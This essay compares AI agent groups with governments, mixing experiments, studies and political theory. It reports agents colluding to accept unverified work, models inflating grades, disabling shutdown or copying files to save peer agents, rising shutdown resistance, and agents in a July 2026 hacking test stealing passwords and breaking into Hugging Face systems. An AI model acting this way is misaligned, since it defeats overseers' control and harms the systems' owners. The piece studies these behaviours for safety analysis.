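| Condition after the restart | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
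|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, reasons for verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
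| Reward stops, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the behavior. It was not needed to sustain it, as the penalty rows show especially clearly. With a 10-point penalty for accepting without the log, a correct acceptance earns nothing and a mistaken one loses 10 points, while a rejection never loses any. An agent could gain no points from its own verdict by accepting, yet most agents kept accepting.

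The agents' memories kept them colluding. An agent could conclude that a summary was good enough from its record of earlier acceptances, the reasons it had given and the points it had received. It could often still do so after Cahyono deleted part of that record. GPT-6-Luna's collusion depended mainly on the chat, while DeepSeek kept colluding whichever part was deleted. In a small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, agents that could remember only their last five rounds stopped colluding as the rewarded rounds dropped out of memory.

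Simple repetition doesn't explain this, because agents with a record of following one rule still adapted when it changed. Cahyono also took agents that had mostly been rejecting each other's work and changed the rule to allow summaries. In 88 of 90 cases, their first verdict after the change was to accept.

Next, he replaced one member of each pair with a fresh agent. With the reward stopped, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The newcomer never accepted unverified work, so no pair colluded. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agents that their partner was new made no difference, which is evidence against loyalty to a particular partner. Talking to a colluder was also not enough to make the newcomers adopt the habit.

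While collusion was still rewarded, newcomers learned to collude, usually more readily when paired with an experienced colluder than in fresh pairs. Within five rounds, collusion developed in 13 of 15 Gemini pairs with one experienced member, compared with 4 of 15 fresh pairs. For GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15. DeepSeek agents colluded so quickly that experience made no difference. Using a newcomer that ran on a different model didn't reliably prevent collusion, which returned in 69 of 90 such runs. A manager who dismisses a dishonest clerk but keeps the bonus that rewarded the dishonesty should expect a similar result.

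Obedience fails as a general explanation because only nine of the 45 histories began with an explicit agreement, and none of GPT-6-Luna's did. The other 36 lasted almost as well after the reward stopped.

Finally, Cahyono removed the cause of the problem by telling the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and then planted mistakes in Bob's work. Alice accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, even with her memory of colluding intact. The agents could now follow the rule, and reading the log was also the best way to reach the right verdict, so the rule and the reward no longer conflicted. The agents had found a way around one particular obstacle and stopped using it when the obstacle was gone, rather than developing a general tendency to approve each other's work.

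The results come mainly from one game with an impossible rule, and Cahyono selected pairs that had begun colluding within ten rounds, so the rates may overstate how persistent collusion is. In a different task that involved searching databases, telling GPT-6-Luna pairs that the reward had stopped reduced their collusion to 1 of 25 rounds.

### Saving another model from shutdown

These experiments gave agents little opportunity to help another agent without benefiting themselves. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, did give them that opportunity. It gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, office tasks in which doing the job properly would lead to another AI agent's shutdown. In one task, the model had to grade the other agent's financial results, which deserved a C, and a C meant shutdown. In another, it had to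 move recent files off a server that was about to close, and the file containing the other agent was too old to be moved.

The researchers gave the models a record of how well they had worked with the other agent, but never asked them to protect it. All eight models protected it in some way, by inflating its grade, switching off the shutdown mechanism, copying its file to safety or behaving well only when they expected to be monitored. In some conditions they did so up to 99% of the time. They protected the other agent more strongly when the record described it as cooperative, but they also protected uncooperative partners.

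Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly. According to Fortune (2026), it called the shutdown "unethical" and argued that its peer deserved an appeals process. Such a refusal obstructs the person in charge, but it lets them see what is happening, unlike an inflated grade.

The other agent didn't ask for help, the task offered no points for saving it, and the model had not watched anyone else do so. Obedience to a peer, reward within the task and copying of other agents therefore can't explain the results, but imitation of humans still could. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai points out in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) that these models learned from human writing, and that humans tend to protect one another. A model might reproduce that pattern without caring about the other agent.

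Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied to such criticism that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and does not imply an intrinsic motive. Fortune (2026) nevertheless quotes the team suggesting possible motives, such as "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or something like AI solidarity. A model with a general aversion to harm might protect anyone, whereas one with AI solidarity would favour machines over people.

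Other researchers later repeated part of the study with five models and found broadly the same pattern, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points. They also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models they tested this way protected the human about as much as they protected the AI. This is evidence against AI solidarity, but it does not show which one a model would protect if it had to choose between a human and another AI.

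The design allows other explanations. Axios reports criticism that the models may have recognised the test as artificial and acted accordingly. The record of past cooperation might make a model fond of its partner, but it is also evidence that the partner does useful work, so a model could raise the grade because it thinks the shutdown is a mistake.

In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found that mentioning a peer can make a model more likely to resist its own shutdown. GPT-4o resisted in 1% of cases when no peer was mentioned and 43% when one was, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 2% to 83%. Concern for the peer does not obviously explain this, because the peer was not facing shutdown. The mention of another agent may instead have changed how the models interpreted the situation. The reaction isn't universal, since some of the four models Yang tested complied.

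Cahyono also tested whether partners in rule-breaking would lie for each other. An auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete log. The truthful answer was no, and the partner would lose 10 points if the agent gave it. The colluding agents had broken the rule in 50 of their 60 verdicts in the same rounds, but all 60 of their answers to the auditor were truthful. Unlike police officers who keep a code of silence, they did not cover for each other. However, the test used one model and only ten histories, and the stakes were much lower than a shutdown.

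## Whether governments and AI groups seek power

AI agents act together against their instructions when they copy one another's cheats or inflate another agent's grade to save it from shutdown. But orchestras and lifeboat crews cooperate closely for years without trying to take anything over, so the warning about AI groups also depends on their having a motive to seek power. Scholars have proposed several such motives for governments, and writers on AI safety have proposed one for AI.

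### Three clerks and a master key

Suppose three warehouse clerks each take the master key without permission. Ana needs to get into a locked storeroom to count the stock by Friday. Ben is afraid of losing his job and thinks the company won't fire someone who controls the doors. Carla likes deciding who can go where.

All three seek power in the sense used here, because they take more control than their jobs permit. Ana seeks power for a task, Ben for survival and Carla for its own sake. Nobody could tell their motives apart by watching them take the key, but their later behaviour differs. Ana puts the key back after the count, Ben relaxes once he has a permanent contract, and Carla starts looking for more keys. Motives can also change. Ana may realise that the key would be useful for next month's count and decide to keep it.

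### Niskanen's bureau

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen explained the growth of government by what officials gain from it. He argued that a bigger budget brings the head of a bureau more salary, prestige and influence. A bureau is often the only supplier of its service and knows much better than the legislature what the service costs. It can therefore offer a fixed amount of service for a fixed budget, which the legislature can only accept or reject.

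Suppose *Q* coastguard patrols are worth 100*Q* − *Q*² to the public and cost 60*Q*. Each extra patrol is worth less than the one before, roughly 100 − 2*Q*, so the efficient number is reached when this value falls to 60, the cost of one patrol. That happens at 20 patrols, which are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, leaving the public 400 better off.

The head of the bureau wants the biggest budget the legislature will accept, and the legislature will accept any budget that is no worse than having no coastguard. The limit is 40 patrols, where total value equals total cost (100*Q* − *Q*² = 60*Q*). The budget is then 2,400, twice the efficient one. The extra 20 patrols cost 1,200 but are worth only 800, which cancels the public's gain of 400 from the first 20.

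Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, objected that senior officials gain little from a large budget as such. Most of a pensions department's budget, for example, goes to pensioners. An official who fights for a larger one also has to share any benefit with colleagues, which is Olson's free-rider problem again. Dunleavy argued that senior officials would rather do interesting work in a small, elite office close to ministers, and would happily give routine work to others. In the late 1980s the British government began moving such work into separate agencies, and many senior officials went along with it, which is hard to explain if they wanted the largest possible departments.

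Niskanen later decided that officials care most about their discretionary budget, the part left over after they have paid for the service. In the example, that is 40*Q* − *Q*², which is largest at 20 patrols. The bureau would then run the efficient number of patrols, charge 1,600 for them and spend 400 of that on comfortable offices and extra staff. A small change in what officials want halves the size of the service.

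Asking openly for a bigger budget is part of a bureau chief's job. The chief is seeking power only if they go further, for instance by misleading the legislature about costs.

### Rulers who needed money for wars

The sociologist Charles Tilly explained the growth of European states without assuming that anyone wanted a large state. In his account, rulers wanted to defeat their rivals and needed money for armies. They sent out tax collectors, who needed records of who owned what, courts to settle disputes and soldiers to deal with people who refused to pay. Rulers also disarmed local lords who might have resisted. The rulers who raised the most money tended to win, and they absorbed the territories of those who lost. Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

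Charles Tilly summed up his argument in the line "War made the state, and the state made war." He compared state-making to a protection racket, because rulers charged their subjects for protection against wars they had often helped to start.

The main criticism is that war doesn't always have this effect. The sociologist Miguel Centeno found that governments in nineteenth-century Latin America paid for their wars largely with foreign loans and customs duties, and ended up with debts instead of effective tax offices. War seems to strengthen a state only if the ruler has to raise the money at home and already has enough control to do it.

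### Mearsheimer's frightened states

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known argument that states seek power because of their situation. *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) starts from five assumptions. No authority stands above states, which scholars of international relations call anarchy. Great powers have the weapons to hurt one another. No state can be certain what another intends. Great powers want above all to survive, and they act rationally.

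Under these assumptions, even a state that isn't aggressive has reason to fear its neighbour, because no higher authority will protect it and it can't be certain what the neighbour intends. The surest way to be safe is to be much stronger, and the neighbour reasons in the same way. Mearsheimer concluded that great powers look for chances to gain power at one another's expense and stop only when they dominate their region, a position called *offensive realism*.

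Defensive realists accept most of the assumptions but not the conclusion. They point out that a state that grows too strong frightens others into uniting against it, as Napoleon's France did. Defending territory is also often easier than conquering it. A state that wants to survive may therefore be safest with only enough power to deter an attack. Mearsheimer replies that nobody can know how much power will be enough in twenty years.

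In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon raised a different problem. War is expensive, so there should usually be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100. State A would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. On average, A would get 50 from a war and B would get 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves neither side worse off than war would.

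Anarchy and fear are therefore not enough to explain why states fight. Fearon argued that states fight mainly because they have reasons to bluff about their strength and because they can't bind themselves to keep a deal. A state that expects its rival to grow stronger and demand more later may prefer to fight now.

States also have no office that limits how they treat one another, so a state that arms itself against a neighbour isn't necessarily exceeding its powers. Mearsheimer's argument doesn't show by itself that governments exceed their powers at home. Tilly's account connects conduct abroad to conduct at home, because in it rivalry between rulers drives them to take more from their own subjects.

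### Fetching the coffee

Instrumental convergence, the main argument that AI would seek power, also starts from the agent's situation. It comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's list of widely useful means includes survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". On this view, even a robot that doesn't fear death has a reason to avoid it until it has fetched the coffee.

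In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into a theorem. They studied simplified worlds with a finite number of situations, where a reward function scores each situation and an ideal agent collects as much reward as possible.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with two places, A and B, where it can stay as long as it likes. The agent is patient, so only where it ends up matters. Suppose the rewards for being off, at A and at B are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and A or B has the highest in the other four. The agent should therefore enter the room in those four cases, although nobody gave it a desire to survive or to have choices.

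Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of possible goals. In symbols, the power of a situation *s* is

POWER(*s*) = [(1 − *γ*)/*γ*] × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent can no longer change. E is the average over possible reward functions. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience, and the fraction in front converts a total into an average per step. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of being off is 1/2. In the room it is 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of two places. With nine places to choose from, it would be 9/10.

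The general theorem applies when one action leaves the agent with options equivalent to all those another action would leave, and perhaps more. Rearranging any reward function's rewards among the situations in every possible way gives a set of reward functions, and at least as many of them favour the first action as favour the second. This is why staying alive in the video game Pac-Man is best under most reward functions, even those unrelated to the game's score.

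Whether an agent seeks power depends partly on its patience. An agent that cares only about its next step has no reason to keep its options open, because it will never use them.

The theorem covers ideal agents in finite worlds. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended it to many less-than-ideal ways of making decisions. But neither result shows that AI agents would take power from people, which Turner and colleagues offer only as a conjecture. They add that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so the rewards are not random.

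### Milk, roulette and Dreamland

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random. His conclusions about what it would probably do are much weaker than Bostrom's. If the agent has only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. If it has more, it leans towards options that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, or give it more choices later.

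These leanings don't amount to a desire for power. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time if it stopped to gather resources. Even a preference for more choices can conflict with survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either end a game safely or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

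Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he won't try to become one because he doesn't think the money is worth the effort.

Southan, Ward and Semler dispute another item on Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has.

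In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) focuses on how much power an agent would seek. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, even if they were sure to get away with it, because they care about other things too. An argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity has to show that AI agents would want power strongly enough to accept that result. The theorem doesn't show this, because an agent with many options might use them to save whales rather than to disempower humanity.

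Thorstad also questions how the theorem counts goals. He replaces the single "off" state in the example with "Dreamland", ten connected states in which the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. Ten of the twelve places where the agent can end up are now in Dreamland, so by the same counting it should go there for most reward functions. If that's right, designers can make AI safe by building a Dreamland. But if a clever agent would notice that the ten states are really the same, we can't infer much about its behavior from the number of states, and the argument about switching off is no longer convincing either.

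This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast. How likely an agent is to avoid shutdown depends on what it learned to value in training, and counting possible goals doesn't measure that.

Thorstad is less convincing when he suggests that language models understand morality well enough to avoid extreme misreadings of their goals. As evidence, he reports that GPT-4o said no when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. But the July agents rarely stopped even when they understood that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task. That attack was far less severe than the global catastrophe Thorstad discusses, so it doesn't refute his main argument.

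In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that power is useful for most goals, but that it is often impossible to say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, whether a fishing boat or a printing press gives its owner more power depends on whether the owner wants to catch fish or spread ideas. This problem is smaller when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would include both the boat and the press. Instrumental convergence is therefore more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that could take control of almost everything than that of agents with ordinary opportunities.

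### Which causes an AI group has

Offensive realism and instrumental convergence both explain power-seeking by an agent's situation rather than by its greed or cruelty, so replacing the agent with another in the same position won't remove the pressure to seek power. Niskanen's explanation depends on the rewards officials receive, so changing those rewards would change their behavior.

The two situational arguments start from different assumptions. Mearsheimer's argument assumes that states want to survive and that they have rivals. A state alone in the world would have nobody to fear and so no reason to arm. In the instrumental convergence argument, rivals aren't necessary, and an agent wants to survive only because it has something left to do. An AI agent with a very long calculation to finish could want more computers even if nobody threatened it.

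An AI group therefore has Mearsheimer's motive for seeking power, fear of others, only in some circumstances. Groups working for competing companies or armies might fear one another. An AI group might also fear the people who can shut it down. Fearon's problem with keeping deals could then be serious, because a company can retrain or switch off a model even after promising not to. But Mearsheimer's argument would still apply only to agents that want to survive.

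The reward AI agents receive in training is their closest equivalent to an official's salary. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that gaining power often leads to useful results, so developers who reward those results may also be rewarding power-seeking. Punishing the power-seeking they see may not help, because a model could learn to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching closely, much as a bureau chief can learn to hide costs from a legislature.

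Tilly's account suggests another possible cause. If companies keep and copy the models that complete the most tasks, and models that take extra access complete more tasks, the habit of taking extra access could spread without any developer or model intending it. Kuipers explained companies' drive to survive in the same way.

Training could turn a means into an end. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained a simple AI agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys themselves, a change like the one from Ana to Carla. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks modern language models are much less likely to make this mistake, since they can easily explain why collecting keys misses the point.

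A group can also have a stronger reason to gather power than any of its members has alone. Suppose a stolen password has a 1% chance of helping any particular agent with its task. An agent working alone would probably not spend an hour looking for one. In a group of 700 agents that share what they find, the same password would help seven of them on average. If the members care about helping one another, all-purpose tools and access become more valuable as the group grows and its members' tasks become more varied. Sharing information therefore matters more to the warning than it first seemed to, because it makes general-purpose power more useful, even though it doesn't create a wish for power.

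### What the July agents wanted access for

The OpenAI agents of July 2026 gathered this kind of power. According to METR, by 9 July they could run programs on a system belonging to a customer of the cloud computing company Modal, which gave them freer access to the internet. Two days later they had access to Hugging Face's systems, and by 13 July they had administrator passwords for OpenAI's own software service. METR is not sure whether they used them.

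Many agents had no clear idea how the access would help. An important coordinator of the Hugging Face attack knew that another agent had already searched similar records and found nothing. It continued because other records might contain something new and because it could "help broader ecosystem". In METR's paraphrase, another agent thought "generic capabilities" could be useful to its peers. A third found passwords for a cloud service, noted that the group had placed no HOLD on them, and concluded it was free to find out what they gave access to. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, because the agents wanted means useful for many purposes before they knew which purposes they would pursue.

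The agents may have collected passwords out of a habit learned in training, rather than because they had worked out that access is generally useful. They were taking a hacking test, and anyone who practises hacking learns to collect passwords. Both explanations predict much the same behavior in such a test, so evidence from agents doing other kinds of work would be more informative.

Whatever led the agents to collect access, most of it was for the test. Nearly all of the 100 agents whose reasons METR analysed wanted to learn about the scorer. Before the break-in, agents had opened Hugging Face accounts and asked for access to private datasets, and a few of them got it. They broke in after their requests went unanswered or they found no way to make one. The successor also seemed to lose interest in the attack once it saw no link to the test, much as Ana would lose interest in the key.

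Survival explains much less, since some of these agents volunteered for experiments that would end their runs. Agents did copy their notes to the message board so that the notes would outlast a restart, but this protected their work more than the agents themselves. The agents also had no rivals of the kind Mearsheimer describes, since the opponent they worried about most was an imaginary scorer.

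There is little sign that the agents sought power for its own sake either. One agent had a key that could restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines, but it decided not to use it that way because of the "huge ethical risks", in METR's paraphrase. It kept using other stolen passwords. When Hugging Face shut the agents out, some just noted that they had lost access or waited for it to return, although one considered making itself a new token.

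The case therefore supports the claim that AI agents will seek power as a means, at least when their task is impossible and they have a lot of time. It doesn't show whether these agents also wanted to rule for long, because their runs ended before such an aim could have become visible. To find out whether agents would give up power they no longer needed, researchers would have to let a group succeed, keep it running and see what it did next. METR's investigation also left open whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

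The access the agents gained could outlast their reasons for wanting it. They posted passwords and tools on the message board, where any later agent could use them for a different purpose. Similarly, Tilly's kings set up tax offices to raise money for the next war, and the offices remained after it ended.

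## Law and legitimacy as limits on governments

The main objection to comparing governments with AI groups is that governments hold power under rules, answer to the people they rule, and can lose office. The tax offices that Tilly's kings set up outlasted the kings' wars, but in a constitutional state a tax office can't collect a tax that parliament has rejected. On 4 July 2024, British voters ended fourteen years of Conservative government. By the next afternoon the prime minister, who had controlled an army and nuclear weapons, had resigned and his main opponent had taken over.

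The strongest form of the objection is that the rules limiting a government office also create its power. A tax inspector can demand a shopkeeper's accounts only because the law gives inspectors that power, and loses it on resigning. A stolen password, by contrast, works for anyone who has it. On this view, the history of governments mostly shows how powerful groups behave under rules, so we can't learn much from it about groups that have none.

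### Weber, Raz and the right to rule

Weber studied legitimacy as people's belief that their ruler has a right to rule, not as the right itself. He knew that people also obey out of habit, fear and self-interest, but he thought these too unreliable for a ruler to depend on alone. He distinguished three grounds for this belief. Subjects may obey a king because his family has always reigned (*traditional* authority), or a prophet or war hero because of extraordinary personal gifts (*charismatic* authority). Under *legal* authority, they obey whoever holds an office created by rules, and only in matters that the rules assign to that office. A driver who pays a parking fine doesn't have to admire the warden, and would ignore an order from the warden to change religion.

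Most governments mix these grounds. Britain has a hereditary king, an occasional prime minister with a devoted following, and a great many statutes.

Rulers need much less force when people believe they have a right to rule, but people can believe this of a tyrant, especially one who controls the newspapers. Philosophers therefore ask what would actually give a ruler that right. Joseph Raz gave an influential answer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that a body normally has authority over people if they would do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directions than by relying on their own judgment. For example, a cook has good reason not to poison anyone, and a food safety agency knows more about bacteria than the cook does. A cook who follows the agency's storage rules will make fewer people ill than one who judges chicken by its smell. The agency therefore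 has authority over how the cook stores chicken, but not over unrelated choices such as how the cook votes.

Democratic theorists object that, on an account like this, a wise dictator could have the right to rule people who never had a say. The same objection applies to a wise machine. Thomas Christiano, for instance, argues that people who disagree about what the law should be can treat one another as equals only by giving everyone an equal say in it. Raz partly allowed for this worry by accepting that in some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Some philosophers think no existing state has a general right to obedience on any account.

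Under both accounts, a government is judged by its relation to the people it directs, and its members' loyalty to one another doesn't count in its favour.

### Hart's rule of recognition

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked what makes something law. An older theory, from John Austin, held that laws are the commands of a sovereign whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody. Hart replied that this makes a legal system too much like armed robbery on a large scale. Austin's theory also can't explain why a new king's first order is law before anyone has formed a habit of obeying him.

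Hart argued that officials share a standard for telling which rules are law, which he called the *rule of recognition*. In Britain, the standard is roughly that whatever Parliament enacts is law. Judges treat this standard as binding on themselves and criticise colleagues who depart from it. It exists because officials use it, and no higher law makes it valid. According to Hart, a society has a legal system when its officials share standards of this kind and most ordinary people obey the resulting laws, for whatever reason.

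A president who announces that he will rule for life changes the law only if judges, clerks and generals treat the announcement as law. But the standards these officials use to identify law may not place any useful limit on the government. Apartheid South Africa had statutes, courts and judges who agreed on how to identify valid law, and Hart thought a wicked rule could still be a law.

Hart's theory also doesn't explain why a ruler with tanks would care what judges think. The state enforces ordinary law, but no higher power enforces the law against the state itself. In *Law for States* (2009), Goldsmith and Levinson compare constitutional law to international law for this reason. Sceptics often say that international law isn't really law because it has no higher power to enforce it, and a constitution doesn't have one either.

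### A ruler and two citizens

Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) that limits on rulers last only if respecting them is in the rulers' own interest. He said this depends on whether citizens can coordinate to defend those limits.

His model has a ruler and two citizens, A and B, who stand for groups such as two regions or two religions. The ruler can leave both alone, wrong one of them or wrong both. The citizens then decide simultaneously whether to resist, and the ruler fails only if both do. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) used the following numbers for an experiment based on the model. Each cell gives the payoffs to the ruler, A and B, in that order.

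| The ruler wrongs | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| A | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| B | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

When the ruler succeeds in wronging a citizen, that citizen loses 6 points, of which 3 are wasted and 3 go to the ruler. If the ruler wrongs only one citizen, the ruler gives 1 of the ruler's 3 points to the other citizen as a bribe. A citizen who resists always loses 1 point. If both citizens resist, the ruler gets nothing, even after wronging nobody.

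Suppose the ruler and the two citizens play once, and the ruler wrongs A. B gets 9 points by standing aside and only 8 or 7 by resisting, so B stands aside. A expects this and gives in, because resisting alone would leave A with 1 point instead of 2. The ruler ends up with 8 points instead of 6, although the three together have 19 instead of 22. Wronging both citizens would be riskier, since each would then gain by resisting if the other did.

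If the game goes on indefinitely, the citizens can do better. Suppose each resists every wrong, whoever the victim is, for as long as the other has always done the same. Once either fails to, both give up and the ruler wrongs them both from then on. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a citizen values a point in the next round compared with a point now. When the ruler wrongs A, B can resist and get 7 now and 8 in every later round, or stand aside and get 9 now and 2 in every later round. Resisting is better if

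7 + 8*δ*/(1 − *δ*) > 9 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which is true when *δ* is greater than 1/4. B gives up 2 points today to avoid losing 6 in every round to come. A ruler who expects this leaves both citizens alone, because 6 points are better than none.

The plan works only if A and B agree about what counts as a wrong. If the ruler taxes A's trade, A may call it robbery while B calls it an ordinary tax. If B then does nothing, A will conclude that B has broken the agreement. A constitution can help by setting limits on the ruler in advance. If it forbids any tax that parliament hasn't approved, both citizens can see when the ruler breaks the rule, and each knows that the other can see it too. Weingast, whom Econlib quotes, writes that citizens usually agree on such limits through a pact. He adds that successful constitutions lower the stakes of politics, since people have less reason to break the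 rules to stay in power if they know they can lose it and still keep what they value most.

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the idea to law in general. Ordinary people can enforce rules without a central authority by refusing to deal with those who break them, but they need a common standard for what deserves punishment and an institution that can state it. On this account, the qualities lawyers admire in law, such as clarity, openness and stability, have a practical use, because people can't coordinate on a rule that is secret or changes every week.

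The repeated game also has a stable outcome in which the ruler wrongs A forever while B collects the bribe, so the model doesn't predict that rulers will behave well.

### What students did in the ruler's place

Cason and Mui had students at Purdue and Monash universities play the game for money. The instructions avoided words like "ruler" and "resist", so the players chose between letters with payoffs attached. In some sessions the two citizens could privately tell each other what they intended to do, but they didn't have to do it. The table shows how often the ruler wronged someone after the first 20 rounds.

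| Who played together | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| New partners every round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same partners for a random period, 8 rounds on average | 87.9% | 53.2% |
| Same partners for 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| Same partners for 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% |

Playing repeatedly with the same partners helped less than Weingast's model might suggest, partly because the ruler can use repetition too. If B, the citizen taking the bribe, resists, the ruler can make B the next victim and see whether A, the first victim, will resist on B's behalf. Students playing the ruler often did this. Of the eight-round games where the wrongs continued, 9 began with only the bribed citizen resisting, and in 8 of those the ruler turned on that citizen. Cason and Mui then shuffled the citizens' labels each round so that the ruler couldn't tell who had resisted, which protected citizens much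 as a secret ballot protects voters. With this protection, bribed citizens resisted significantly more often.

Messages helped most when they came from the citizen who stood to gain from the wrong. The two citizens resisted together in 48% to 70% of cases when both promised to resist, but in at most 4% when only the victim did. The ruler couldn't read these messages, whereas a real ruler who taps telephones can find out who is planning to help whom and act first.

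A later experiment, *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015), found the same rates of wrongdoing and resistance when a group made each decision. The stakes in both experiments were small and nobody risked prison, so the percentages can't be applied to real politics. But the experiments do show that people can understand a ruler's divide-and-conquer strategy and still fail to stop it.

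### Courts, elections and taxes

Dividing power among several bodies makes it easier to notice when someone in government exceeds their legal powers. When a court rules that a president has acted unlawfully, the news reaches people at about the same time, including those who don't trust the opposition or haven't read the constitution. The members of each body also have a selfish reason to object when another body takes over their work. James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, counted on this when he wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition".

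Elections set a date by which a ruler has to face voters. If a president cancels an election, every citizen gets the same signal at once, and the cancellation is harder to explain away than a slow increase in arrests. Losing parties also have a reason to accept the result of an election if they expect a fair chance of winning the next one.

The need for money also restrains rulers. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 prohibited levying taxes, or keeping an army in peacetime, without Parliament's consent. A king who wanted soldiers had to keep asking Parliament for money, and Parliament could ask for something in return. This restraint is missing when a ruler lives on oil revenue and doesn't need to ask for money.

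Limits can make a ruler stronger. Suppose a pretender to a throne promises land to the captains who fight for him. Once he has won, he may prefer to break his promise, and captains who foresee this won't join him. But if they meet in a council where all of them would learn that he had cheated one, they could desert him together. The captains then have reason to believe his promise, so he can raise a larger army than a rival whom nobody can hold to account. Even an absolute ruler can therefore have a reason to accept some limits, though these protect his supporters rather than his subjects.

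### Officials and soldiers who refuse

Rulers need other people to collect taxes and guard the palace. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, head of the German government. Senior civil servants refused to take his orders, the central bank refused to pay out money on his signature, and workers across the country went on strike. Kapp gave up after about four days.

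In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly, and commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag members out of the building. The 190 members who got inside voted to end martial law, and Yoon withdrew it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited the end of martial law partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who acted half-heartedly.

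An officer's refusal doesn't always stop an order from being carried out. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities replaced him and sent him to prison. In June, troops including his own carried out the crackdown under other commanders, killing hundreds of people and perhaps many more.

A soldier deciding whether to refuse an order has much the same problem as citizen A. A soldier who refuses alone faces a court martial, but if most of the regiment refuses, there may be nobody to hold one. Law can help in the way Weingast describes. Soldiers who know that an order is plainly illegal can expect their comrades to know it too, which makes refusing less dangerous for each of them. Orders that are not clearly legal or illegal are harder to refuse, so a ruler has an interest in keeping the law unclear.

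### Governments without limits

The objection to the comparison fits constitutional governments fairly well, but many governments have had few of these limits. Stalin ruled under a constitution that promised free speech, and no court or election could have removed him. Weingast (2009), in *Why are Developing Countries so Resistant to the Rule of Law?*, divides societies into "open access orders", which include the developed countries, and "natural states", which include most developing ones. A natural state keeps the peace by giving powerful groups valuable privileges, so that they gain more from cooperating than from fighting. This limits the ruler somewhat, since taking those privileges away would risk a war, but it does little to protect people who lack military power or wealth.

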